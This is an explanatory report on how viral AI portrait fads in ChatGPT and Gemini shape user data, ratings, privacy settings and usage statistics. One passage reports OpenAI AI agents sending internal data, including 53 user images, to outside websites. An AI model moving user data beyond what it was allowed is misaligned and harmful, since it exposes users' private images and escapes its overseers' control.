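# How viral consumer trends shift the data and feedback that AI companies collect

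## How consumer use becomes training data, feedback and tests

In a viral AI trend, huge numbers of people ask the same system for nearly the same thing within a few days or weeks. The best-known examples are portraits. In 2025, people used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to redraw family photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Later that year, they used Google's Gemini to make images of themselves as toy figurines, and in September 2026, 1980s-style portraits were popular. Such a trend can bring a company hundreds of millions of similar requests from an unusual mix of people and countries.

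A fad can matter to AI companies long after it ends, because they train new models on some of their users' conversations, collect ratings, and look at how people use a product when deciding what to build and test next. A *burst* is a rise in use over days or weeks in which one fad brings in largely similar requests. Suppose portraits normally make up 2 percent of requests (their *baseline share*) and a burst raises them to 20 percent for two weeks. A company that took its data from those two weeks, without correcting for the burst, would overestimate the share of portrait requests in the other fifty weeks of the year.

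Whether anything like this happens depends on how requests end up in datasets, which is easiest to see by following one request.

### One selfie, four routes

A woman sees her friends' 1980s-style portraits on Instagram, opens ChatGPT, uploads a selfie and pastes in a prompt that somebody else wrote. The first picture gets her chin wrong and the second gets her hair wrong, and she complains each time. She likes the third, so she taps the thumbs-up and posts it. In perhaps five minutes, she has left behind a photograph, a prompt, three generated pictures, two complaints, a rating and a public post.

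Most directly, the company may train on the conversation and the upload. OpenAI lists prompts, responses, images and files among the content it may use to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. *Training-eligible data* is content that the company's terms and the user's settings allow it to train on, whether or not it does. Retries are part of the same conversation, so they are eligible too. They are arguably the most informative part, since each one pairs a picture with the user's reason for rejecting it. Neither OpenAI nor Google has disclosed whether it treats a retry as negative feedback on the previous picture.

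A company can also store the thumbs-up as a record of what people like and use many such records to steer a model, as explained below.

Even if a chat is never used for training, it adds to usage statistics, such as counts of image requests, photo uploads and perhaps requests from the user's country. OpenAI's privacy policy (2026) allows the company to aggregate or de-identify personal data and use the result to analyse how people use its services, add features and do research. Google also generates metrics on how people use Gemini, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Such statistics can also shape tests. OpenAI tells customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, that data they choose to share will help it identify usage patterns, measure quality and inform future evaluation. This is an unusually plain statement of the link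 between use and testing, but it concerns business customers who volunteer their data, not people making portraits.

Finally, the portrait is now on the public web. OpenAI trains on freely accessible internet content, including public posts, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. A crawler could pick up the picture and its caption months later, and her ChatGPT settings don't apply to that copy. OpenAI instead lets website owners block its crawler. Posting the portrait on Instagram also makes it available to Meta, which owns the platform. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta tells users it trains on posts, photos and captions shared on its products, but not on private messages. A picture made by one company's model can therefore help train another company's model, and scraped image datasets already contain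 AI-made pictures.

### How ratings train a model

In pre-training, developers train a model to predict missing or upcoming pieces of an enormous body of material, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In the later stages, called *post-training*, developers shape the model with examples, ratings and rewards. In the simplest version, they take a request with a good answer and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more probable. Real conversations are an obvious source of requests, though OpenAI does not disclose how much it uses them at each stage.

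Nobody can easily write down the correct answer to "make me look like 1985". Looking at two portraits and picking one is far easier. Developers therefore collect *preference data*: records of which of two or more outputs a person chose, or of whether they rated one up or down. With these records they train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts what people will prefer. A common method gives each output a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

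1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean that people would be equally likely to pick A or B. If A scores one point higher, about 73 percent would pick it, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent would. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. (A lone thumbs-up has no rejected alternative, so developers may instead train a model to predict how likely a thumbs-up is.) Once trained, the reward model scores the main model's outputs in place of people, and further training makes the high-scoring kind more common.

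A reward model contains no information about why anyone clicked. A user who gives her AI-generated portrait a thumbs-up may have liked the likeness, the hair or the thought of her friends' reactions, but the record contains only the request, the picture and the rating. The scores also reflect only the people who chose to rate, on the days they did. Because developers apply the reward model repeatedly during training, a quirk in it can affect responses well beyond the requests that caused it, as OpenAI found with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

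Users' own clicks provide only part of the feedback that AI companies collect. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents to report that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads a prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes includes a summary of the user's earlier requests and where in the world they may live. Contractors can therefore record preferences on a user's prompt even if that user has never clicked thumbs up or down.

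If prompts reach paid raters in proportion to traffic, a fad changes what they work on, even though the raters are the same people as before, but it may make no difference if OpenAI picks prompts by topic. Portraits may also never enter this scheme, since the instruction guide that Cox quotes is about written replies and asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

### What OpenAI and Google allow themselves

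On personal accounts, OpenAI and Google may use chats for training unless the user opts out. ChatGPT's setting is called "Improve the model for everyone", and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists it as on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Gemini's equivalent, Keep Activity, also controls whether chats appear in the user's history. The table shows OpenAI's rules as of August to early December 2026 and Google's as of August 10, 2026.

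| Situation | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting on | OpenAI may train on conversations, images and files | Google uses chats and uploaded photos to improve its services, including by training models |
| Setting off | No training on new conversations | No training on future chats |
| Temporary chat | No training; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety | No training; Google keeps the chat for 72 hours |
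| User sends a rating with the setting off | OpenAI may train on the entire conversation | Google may use the rating, the last 24 hours of chats and any uploads in them |
| Business account | No training by default | Different terms may apply |

Most people would get the row on ratings wrong. If someone who has opted out of training then rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that makes the conversation available for training again, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. With Gemini, one rating can cover several chats. During a fad a person may try a dozen photographs in an evening, over several chats, and a single thumbs-down can send all of them to Google, which keeps reviewed feedback and the associated chats for up to three years. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Anthropic stores the whole related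 conversation for up to five years.

The exception also skews the data, because users who switch the setting off contribute only the conversations that pleased or annoyed them enough to click a feedback button. A company can draw on ordinary conversations only from users who leave the setting on.

When a user opts out, OpenAI promises not to train on their *new* conversations, but it may still train on a portrait they made for a fad the day before. Deleting the old chat helps, because OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for legal or security reasons.

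When Gemini users delete their activity, Google still keeps any chats that human reviewers have seen. It sends some chats to reviewers, first disconnecting the chats from the user's account if the reviewers work for outside contractors. The reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, whereas unreviewed activity expires after 18 months by default. It has applied the same rules to uploaded photos since September 2025. A portrait request from September 2026 that reached a reviewer could therefore still be on file in 2029.

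Neither setting stops the company from using chats for improvement in every case. Google says Gemini settings don't control whether it turns chats into anonymized data to improve its services. That wording is broad enough to cover usage statistics and possibly more. By November 2026, OpenAI had an exception for Trusted Access programs such as Daybreak, which give people access for sensitive cybersecurity work. OpenAI may use those sessions to improve its models even when the setting is off, though hardly any portrait-makers will be in such a program.

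Because business use is excluded from training-eligible data by default, portrait fads, which happen among consumers, make up a larger share of that data than of all requests. Suppose half of a company's requests come from business accounts and a fad accounts for 10 percent of all requests, every one of them from consumers. The fad then makes up 20 percent of the eligible data, twice its share of all requests.

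### The Stanford study of six developers

Other AI companies have practices similar to OpenAI's and Google's. King and colleagues at Stanford University examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly the versions in effect in May 2025. They started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to find policies shown during sign-up or in the settings. They then labelled passages by hand according to the practice described, using a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. A second team member checked each person's labels. They didn't use language models for this work because they didn't trust them to be accurate.

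The researchers concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. This conclusion is tentative partly because Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may review and retain users' interactions, including images, to improve services such as AI models.

Anthropic joined the other five only in August 2025, having previously trained on chats only if users opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as a move to training by default. Both descriptions are accurate, since users can opt out of a setting that is on by default. But the default probably affects the outcome more than the choice does, because most people never change a default. A year later, Barrett's *Rogue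 AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) reported that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out.

The study found that four of the six developers appear to train on minors' chats. Google does so for users aged 13 to 18 who opt in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI do too, because these companies accept users from age 13 and don't describe treating their data separately. The inference is weakest for Amazon, which the paper's summary table marks as *not* allowing teenagers' accounts. It has since become stronger for OpenAI, which now tells parents they can manage whether a linked teenager's conversations are used to improve its models. That control would be pointless if OpenAI never used such conversations. Of the other two developers, Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, and Microsoft says it doesn't train on the data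 it collects from signed-in minors.

The study is less clear about photographs, which matter for portrait trends. King and colleagues write in the text that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft may train on images that users upload, but their table of data sources lists "no" for Google and "not specified" for the other two. The 2026 wording from OpenAI and Google confirms that both may train on them, since it explicitly names images or photos. Microsoft adds in its policy that it tries to strip metadata from images and blur faces, which would remove much of the information in a selfie.

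### What the companies do not publish

Policies establish what a company may do. King and colleagues argue that "may" amounts to "does" unless the company explicitly disclaims it. This is reasonable for chats in general, since OpenAI writes without hedging that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, and Google is equally direct that it uses saved activity to train generative models. But the argument doesn't work for any particular kind of data, because permission to train on a Ghibli portrait does not show that anyone trained on one.

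One accidental leak has shown that user images do reach OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, as its policies allow. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had sent data from those systems to outside websites. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the data included 53 images people had put into ChatGPT, all from users who had not opted out of training. OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, so there is no way to tell whether any came from a portrait fad. The presence of an image in these systems also doesn't show that a released model learned from it.

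OpenAI (2025) describes in general terms some of what it does to data before training. It uses a tool called Privacy Filter to mask personal details such as names and phone numbers. It also removes duplicate content, filters out spam and adult material, and uses synthetic data (examples that models generate) to fill in areas where real data is "sparse or imbalanced". These steps could reduce the effect of a viral trend on the training data. Removing duplicates would reduce thousands of copies of the same pasted prompt to one. It would do much less to reduce a million images of different faces in the same style, unless OpenAI counts those as duplicates, and it doesn't define the term.

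OpenAI and Google don't publish the figures needed to determine how much a fad matters. Neither discloses what fraction of eligible chats it samples, whether it balances the sample by topic, country or date, or how much consumer data went into any given model. Both describe their filtering without giving thresholds or rates. In the invented fortnight when portraits rose from 2 to 20 percent of requests, two companies with the same privacy policy could each sample a million chats and collect very different numbers of portrait requests. The one that sampled at random would collect about 200,000, while the one that held each topic to its baseline share would collect 20,000.

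## Portrait fads in ChatGPT: Studio Ghibli in 2025 and the 1980s in 2026

OpenAI doesn't disclose how it samples conversations for training, but since September 2025 it has published figures on what people use ChatGPT for. Those figures, together with estimates from firms that track apps and websites, give a rough idea of how much two portrait fads changed the mix of requests and how much of the change lasted.

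### The Ghibli wave

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator for ChatGPT as part of its GPT-4o model. It could redraw a photograph in a new style while keeping everyone in it recognisable. GZERO Media reported that Ghibli-style pictures were all over social media within hours. Two days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the models, and OpenAI limited how many images people could make. On March 31, he wrote that ChatGPT had added a million users in the past hour. According to Cyprus Mail, Altman compared this with ChatGPT's launch in 2022, when it took five days to reach its first million.

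Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, posted in early April that more than 130 million users had made over 700 million images in roughly the first week, and that India was now ChatGPT's fastest-growing market. That is a little over five images per user. The average is consistent with people trying a few photographs and asking for corrections, but it could also come from many people making one image each and a smaller group making dozens.

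Lightcap's total covers every picture people made with the new tool, including logos, memes and party invitations, and OpenAI has not published a separate count of Ghibli portraits. The total also understates demand because usage was limited. The Ghibli wave does not fully explain ChatGPT's growth in India, since ChatGPT was already spreading fast outside rich countries. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025, adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

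### Newcomers and returning users

Counts of ChatGPT's users varied widely that spring. The market research firm Similarweb estimated that weekly users had passed 150 million for the first time that year. Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, put the ChatGPT app's weekly users at more than 200 million. OpenAI's own figure at the end of March was 500 million.

Similarweb has no access to OpenAI's accounts, so it estimates use largely from website traffic and probably missed many people who only use the phone app. Sensor Tower's figure leaves out people who only use the website. The two estimates add up to well under OpenAI's 500 million, even though the sum counts people twice if they use both the app and the website. But OpenAI's number is more consistent with Lightcap's. His 130 million image-makers would be 26 percent of OpenAI's weekly users but 87 percent of Similarweb's, and it's hard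 to believe that so large a share of users made a picture that week.

Outside estimates are better at tracking changes. In the week of the launch, downloads of the ChatGPT app rose 11 percent and its weekly users rose 5 percent, according to Sensor Tower data published by Cyprus Mail. A week later, after OpenAI had finished opening the generator to free accounts, downloads rose 216 percent and weekly users rose 27 percent, Sensor Tower's Pandey (2025) reported in *MMM*.

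ChatGPT's app had more than 200 million weekly users in launch week, so the 27 percent rise the week after added at least 54 million. Yet the app-data firm Appfigures estimates that the image generator brought in only about 12 million downloads above the usual level over 28 days (Nelson, *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads*). These figures come from firms that use different methods, and neither firm covers people who signed up on the website, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the additional app users already had ChatGPT on their phones and had stopped opening it every week.

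Returning users would also have kept whatever training setting they had before.

### How OpenAI sorts messages by topic

The main evidence on what people asked for, which the user counts don't measure, is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists and researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. It analysed a random selection of messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI has since turned the exercise into a regular data release called OpenAI Signals. Version 3.0, dated October 26, 2026, draws on a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*).

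No researcher reads the messages. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the procedure as it stood in an earlier release, with a smaller monthly sample:

1. OpenAI draws messages at random from the month's traffic.
2. A language model removes personal details, and OpenAI separates each message from the account that sent it.
3. Another language model assigns each message a label from a fixed list. It gets up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context.
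4. OpenAI counts the labels and adds a little random noise to the published totals, so that nobody can work backwards to an individual.

The context in step 3 is important for portraits because a message like "Bigger hair, please" could refer to a haircut, a character in a novel or a generated image, and only the previous messages show which. Version 3.0 has 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. One topic, multimedia, covers creating, analysing and retrieving images and other media. The *multimedia share* is the percentage of messages in that topic. It can't be read as a portrait share, because a request for a wedding invitation or a question about what's in a photograph may also count as multimedia.

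Harvard's David Deming, who co-wrote the study, said in his newsletter Forklightning that classifying messages is "an art rather than a science". The team tested the classifier by comparing its labels with people's judgments on messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI cites the 2024 version of WildChat, which predates the Ghibli trend, so the test can't have shown how well the classifier handles a surge in portrait requests.

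The study and Signals also sample differently. The study drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each, while Signals draws directly from all messages. If one person makes a portrait in 2 messages and another gets help with an essay in 18, the study's method gives the two conversations equal weight, so multimedia's share is 50 percent. The Signals method gives all 20 messages equal weight, so the share is 10 percent. Real differences are much smaller, but OpenAI warns that some shares vary between the two.

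With a million messages and a true share of 8.8 percent, random sampling would typically throw the estimate off by only about 0.03 percentage points. Mislabelled messages and people missing from the data are more serious concerns.

Many people are missing by design. Signals leaves out business accounts, users who give their age as under 18, users who have deleted their accounts and users who have opted out of training. OpenAI presents the last exclusion as a privacy protection, but it has a useful side effect for anyone interested in training data. A sample of consumer messages without the people who opted out should look roughly like the conversations OpenAI may train on. This is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't describe the sample in those terms, and the match is imperfect in at least three ways:

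- OpenAI appears to train on some teenagers' chats, as the Stanford researchers concluded, and Signals contains none. For a fad that spreads through Instagram and TikTok, that could be a big gap.
- Someone who opts out disappears from the sample entirely, yet her earlier conversations may still be eligible, and so may any conversation she rates afterwards.
- Signals counts messages. An upload of five family photographs has the same weight as "thanks", though the photographs contain far more for an image model to learn from.

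### The peak of April 2025 and the rise that followed

The table combines the Signals figures in Rijo's article with one figure from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The entries for 2025 come from the Chatterji study, as summarised in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025).

| Period | Multimedia share of ChatGPT messages |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2.0% |
| April 2025 | Sharp, temporary peak |
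| Mid-2025 | Just over 7% |
| April to June 2026 | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | 8.8% |

AI Humanist's *More personal less professional* compares the 2025 peak in the study's chart to a shark fin and attributes it to the GPT-4o image generator and its Ghibli pictures.

Lightcap's figure of 700 million images gives a rough estimate of the launch's share of ChatGPT's traffic. According to Deming, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold in the year from June 2024. The two started out roughly equal, so the total grew nearly sixfold. If that growth was steady, traffic in late March 2025 was about two-thirds of its June level. Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by July, which suggests roughly 1.7 billion a day in late March. If each image took one message and the images were spread over seven to nine days, the new generator would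 account for roughly 5 or 6 percent of all messages in that period. The true figure could be a few points higher or lower, partly because complaints and failed attempts also count as messages. Even 5 percent is more than double the share of all multimedia messages in July 2024.

After the Ghibli launch, the share of multimedia messages fell from its peak but settled far above its old level. By July 2025, users were sending 18 billion messages a week, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and 7 percent of those, or nearly 1.3 billion, were multimedia messages. That weekly figure is higher than the number of images users made during the whole Ghibli launch. The comparison is loose, since some of those messages asked about pictures instead of requesting new ones. Still, a company that sampled evenly across 2025 would have collected far more image requests from ordinary weeks than from the week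 of the launch.

OpenAI points to ChatGPT Images 2.0, the generator it released in April 2026, to explain why the multimedia share stayed high, but the release can explain only the later part of the rise. The share had already risen from 2 percent to over 7 percent by mid-2025, and it gained less than a percentage point from then to the second quarter of 2026, if the two data series are comparable. Both series put the share at 2 percent in July 2024, which supports comparing them. OpenAI also says that multimedia use had been rising consistently since the start of 2026, before Images 2.0 came out.

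Another possibility is that the multimedia share rose because other uses moved elsewhere. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5 to 4.6 percent of messages between July 2024 and September 2026, and some of that work has probably moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Signals excludes. When one topic leaves the data, every other topic's share rises. If technical help is left out of both months, multimedia still rises fourfold, from 2.3 to 9.2 percent of the remaining messages.

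Nor does the spread of ChatGPT to new countries account for it. OpenAI's country figures put multimedia at 11.1 percent of messages in Brazil and 4.6 percent in Japan, a gap of 6.5 points. The worldwide share rose by 6.8 points in just over two years. Even if every user had started out with Japanese habits and ended up with Brazilian ones, that wouldn't quite cover the increase. (Some countries are more extreme than these two, since OpenAI's map runs from 0 to 15 percent, but no realistic change in the mix of countries comes close.)

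Existing users must therefore have started asking for more images. Deming similarly found that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from existing users changing what they asked for, and the rest from newer groups of users with different habits.

The Ghibli fad and the new image generator arrived on the same day, so the figures don't show whether people learned to make pictures from the fad or would have taken up a good new generator anyway.

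### Who asks for images

The published breakdowns provide little evidence that portrait fads fill a company's data with young women's selfies, though they cover all multimedia messages rather than portraits specifically.

OpenAI doesn't ask for users' gender, so it classifies users by first name and leaves out names that aren't typically feminine or masculine. Among the users it could classify, 52 percent had feminine names by July 2025. But users with masculine names sent relatively more multimedia messages in the Chatterji study, whose data include the Ghibli wave, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Portraits may skew female but be outweighed by men's other uses of images. Even so, a dataset of ChatGPT image requests from that year would probably have been somewhat more male than ChatGPT's traffic as a whole.

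Users with feminine names rose from 42.2 to 51.8 percent of all messages between July 2024 and September 2026, while the multimedia share quadrupled. If multimedia remained a smaller share of messages from users with feminine names than from users with masculine names, this shift would have slightly slowed its growth.

The evidence on age is more indirect. Adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3 percent of messages in July 2024 and 30.6 percent in September 2026, and the share of users aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7 percent. Image requests multiplied while the adult user base was getting older, so an influx of young adults did not cause the lasting rise, although young adults may still make more pictures per person. The data leave out teenagers, who might change the result considerably. The figures also depend on the ages people declare and vary with the method. Harvard Gazette reported that people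 aged 18 to 25 were sending nearly half of all messages in July 2025, well above the Signals figures for 18- to 24-year-olds at either end of the series.

Multimedia use differs more clearly by country. Multimedia made up 11.1 percent of messages in Brazil and 10.1 percent in Colombia, compared with 7.8 percent worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Messages from Brazil were about 2.4 times as likely to involve images or other media as those from Japan, the home of Studio Ghibli. These differences change each country's share of a multimedia dataset. If a country sent 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages and used multimedia at Brazil's rate, it would send about 7 percent of all multimedia messages. At Japan's rate, it would send about 3 percent.

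Latin America's share of ChatGPT use is also growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that Mexico rose six places and Brazil five in the ranking of countries by messages per person between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica made the biggest gains in the following quarter. The first of these gains came before Images 2.0, so the new generator can't have started the trend, though it may have contributed to it.

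The researchers behind the 2025 study also had a language model judge whether users seemed satisfied. Multimedia and technical help came last. About a third of the interactions in those categories that the model could judge went badly, compared with an eighth of the conversations in which people expressed themselves. Newer image generators may have improved on that. But if the pattern still holds, a portrait fad brings in an unusual number of complaints as well as portraits, and a company that learns from complaints would receive more feedback about details such as chins and hair than about anything else.

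### The 1980s portraits

In early September 2026, people began posting pictures of themselves as they might have looked in the 1980s, with enormous hair, denim jackets, faded colours and film grain. By September 7, Semana's *Cómo convertir su foto al estilo de los años 80* (2026) was explaining to Colombian readers how to make one. Two days later, *Instagram's ChatGPT '80s photo trend goes viral* (2026), from Pakistan's The News International, said Instagram was full of the pictures and reported that almost everyone was using ChatGPT to make them.

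The fad spread quickly between countries and varied from place to place. *1980s Look ChatGPT Prompt* (Dole, 2026) reported that some people in India were asking for retro Bollywood portraits and others for pages from an old family album, and that the film stars Kiara Advani and Kajal Aggarwal had joined in. In Israel, politicians were taking part, according to Maariv's *כולם פתאום באייטיז*. By September 11 the fad had reached the Hungarian press, where Képernyőidő's *Tele lett a közösségi média a 80-as évek fotóival* (2026) grouped it with earlier crazes, including FaceApp's ageing filter and ChatGPT's toy figures.

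So the fad was international, and ChatGPT was its main tool. Its size is harder to establish, because OpenAI has not released a count for the 1980s portraits comparable to Lightcap's. Newspaper coverage is a poor substitute, since editors may cover a fad just because a few celebrities joined in and their own Instagram feeds were full of it.

The multimedia share gives a rough idea of how large the fad could have been. It rose from 7.8 percent in the second quarter to 8.8 percent in September. If the fad caused the entire one-point increase, it would account for about 770 million messages a month at the July 2025 rate of 18 billion messages a week, and ChatGPT has grown since then. The September figure is therefore consistent with a fad of several hundred million requests, but also with a much smaller one, because the share was already rising and might have reached 8.8 percent without the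 fad.

A monthly average also understates a short burst. If the portraits added two points during the middle two weeks of September and nothing in the rest of the month, the monthly average would rise by about one point. A company that sampled only in those two weeks would see about twice the increase that appears in the published data.

Even if the 1980s portraits were as popular as the Ghibli wave, they may have distorted the data less. In early 2025, image requests were a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and the launch seems to have at least doubled them. If image requests already made up about 8 percent of messages when the 1980s portraits spread, an extra 5 percent of messages would increase image requests by around 60 percent. That would still be a large burst, but the dataset would already contain many other pictures.

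The 1980s fad came five months after Images 2.0, so unlike the Ghibli wave, it did not coincide with the launch of a new image generator. If the multimedia share stays up through the winter, that would be some evidence that a fad can change habits without a new product. If the share drops back, the 2025 increase was probably due more to the new generator than to the Ghibli fad.

### The suspicion that the fads exist to collect faces

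Critics of both fads argued that they were a pretext for collecting photographs. In 2025 the privacy researcher Luiza Jarovsky called the Ghibli trend a public relations trick that gave OpenAI access to new personal images. In September 2026 *80-കളിലെ ലുക്കിൽ വീണുപോയോ?*, a Malayalam article in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, warned that the 1980s portraits were a way for millions of people's images to reach OpenAI, with risks to their privacy and security.

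Jarovsky's argument was partly legal. Under European data protection law, a company that scrapes photographs from the web typically has to show that its interest in them isn't outweighed by the rights of the people pictured. The company may have a stronger legal position when someone voluntarily uploads her own photograph. That argument is much weaker for relatives who appear in the photograph, since they may not know that anyone has uploaded it. The uploads are also more useful than most scraped pictures, because many have never been online before.

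OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the charge directly. The closest thing to a reply is its general policy that users can turn training off, along with its statement that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. Neither explains why OpenAI encouraged the fad or what it does with faces.

One accusation is that the fads deliver huge numbers of faces to a company that may train on them. This is true for users who leave the default setting on, but nobody has reported how many faces people uploaded in either fad. Lightcap's figure of 130 million is a count of people who made images, and many of them may have uploaded nothing.

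The other accusation is that OpenAI's purpose was to collect faces. There is no direct evidence for this, and OpenAI had a more ordinary motive, which was revenue. Nelson estimates that consumers spent about $70 million more in the ChatGPT app in the 28 days after the launch, the largest increase after any of the releases he examined. OpenAI also restricted image-making two days into the Ghibli trend, which a company that mainly wanted photographs would have preferred not to do. That isn't conclusive, since overloaded chips would have forced the restriction whatever the company wanted.

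## Figurine and sari portraits in Gemini, 2025

Five months after the Ghibli wave, Google had a portrait fad too. On August 26, 2025, it released the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which most people know by its codename, Nano Banana. The model could edit a photograph while keeping the person in it recognisable. People used it to make portraits of themselves as toy figurines and, in India, as film stars in vintage saris.

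The Gemini fad is better documented than the ChatGPT ones in two respects. Download estimates exist for single countries and even single days, and LMArena, the public website where Google had tested the model, kept a log of how the rush of image requests affected its data.

### Half a billion images in 17 days

On September 4, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, announced that people had edited over 200 million images and that more than 10 million users of the image model Nano Banana were new to the app (9to5Google, 2025). By September 9, the app had 23 million new users, and Google credited the image model for all of them (9to5Google, *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers*, 2025). On September 12, Google (2025) put the number of images at "way over 500 million".

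Gemini users made about 22 million images a day up to September 4, and roughly 37 million a day over the following eight days. The Ghibli wave produced far more, at roughly 100 million images a day in its first week. The Gemini fad started lower, but its daily count was still rising in its third week.

The 23 million newcomers added roughly 5 percent to Gemini's audience, which was about 450 million monthly users in July. They probably made a much larger share of the pictures, since they had come to make pictures, but Google hasn't published that share.

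Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported over 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in its next quarterly results. The app had gained 200 million users between July and late October. At its earlier pace of about 25 million a month since March, it would have gained perhaps 75 million. Nano Banana probably explains much of the difference, though nobody has separated its effect from the effects of Google's other releases and promotions. The app kept growing after the fad and passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026).

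Appfigures' *The AI Race Rages On! The Most Downloaded Apps in September* (2025) estimated that Gemini's downloads jumped from 9 million in August to 40 million in September, mostly from Google's Play Store. The Independent's *Google Gemini overtakes ChatGPT to top app charts* (2025) reported that Gemini had become the most popular iPhone app in Britain and the United States. ChatGPT still had more downloads over all of September, with 45 million worldwide.

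Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. The extra 31 million downloads in September are far fewer than the 200 million monthly users that Gemini gained. Many people use the website, and on Android phones Gemini runs inside the Google app, according to Google's privacy notice, so many users may never have needed to download anything. The download estimates are more useful for comparing dates and countries.

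### From Thailand to India

The figurine craze "started in Thailand", Woodward said in Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*. An influencer there made one, and the idea spread to Vietnam and Indonesia, then more widely. The craze is best documented in India. Gemini led the download charts of Apple's and Google's app stores there from September 10, and Indians downloaded it 414,000 times on September 13, according to Appfigures data that unwire.hk (2025) took from a TechCrunch report. This was 667 percent above the level at the start of the month, which was therefore about 54,000 a day.

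Gemini averaged about 1.3 million downloads a day worldwide in September. India's peak on September 13 was 31 percent of that average, but its share of worldwide downloads that day was probably somewhat lower, because downloads in other countries were presumably also high.

India was already Gemini's largest source of downloads, far ahead of the United States, which had 9.8 million. But of the $6.4 million that iPhone users had spent in the app since its release, Americans accounted for 35 percent and Indians for 1.5 percent, or about $95,000. The gap would be smaller if the figures included Android, which most Indians use. A random sample of requests from mid-September 2025 would probably have included a great many Indian faces, but India would have counted for very little in data weighted by revenue.

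The fad changed as it spread. The figurines suited anyone, including pets. Google's list of popular requests in India also included retro portraits with film grain, soft focus and the look of a 1990s movie, along with black-and-white portraits and giant statues. Storyboard18's *How Google's Nano Banana is changing social media in India* (2025) described Bollywood-inspired portraits in vintage saris. The worldwide totals therefore combine several overlapping bursts, with different subjects and presumably different people. A sari prompt would attract mostly women, and mostly people with some connection to South Asia.

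Woodward also told Business Insider that the app had seen "a very big demographic shift", with "huge growth" among people aged 18 to 34 and more women in an audience that had been heavily male. He gave no percentages. His account is compatible with the finding that men sent relatively more of ChatGPT's image messages, because he was describing who used the Gemini app, while that finding is about who made which requests.

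He added that many of the people who came for pictures went on to use Gemini for other things. If so, a company couldn't undo the fad's effect by deleting the portraits. A student in Jakarta who came for a figurine and stayed for help with chemistry, for example, would also change the mix of chemistry questions. Some of this shift is a gain, since a dataset drawn mainly from young men in rich countries was hardly a fair sample of the world.

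### One prompt and many faces

Portrait fads spread as people copy prompts, and Google itself supplied some in a post for Indian users. They ranged from "Restore and colorize this photo" to a longer prompt for an image of an adult at a tea party with herself as a child.

If 10,000 women paste the same sari prompt and each adds her own selfie, the requests contain the same paragraph 10,000 times, along with photos of different faces in different rooms and light. The faces in the resulting pictures still differ, but the clothes, pose and lighting are nearly the same.

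A model trained only on the text of these 10,000 requests would learn little more than it would from one. An image-editing model would get 10,000 examples of keeping a face the same while changing everything around it, which is the hard part of these edits. But it would learn almost nothing about other edits, such as removing a parked car from a holiday photo.

Some people change the prompt they paste, and Google noticed them adjusting the light, mood and fabric. These edits are more informative about what a particular user wanted than the rest of the prompt, which reflects what an influencer wanted.

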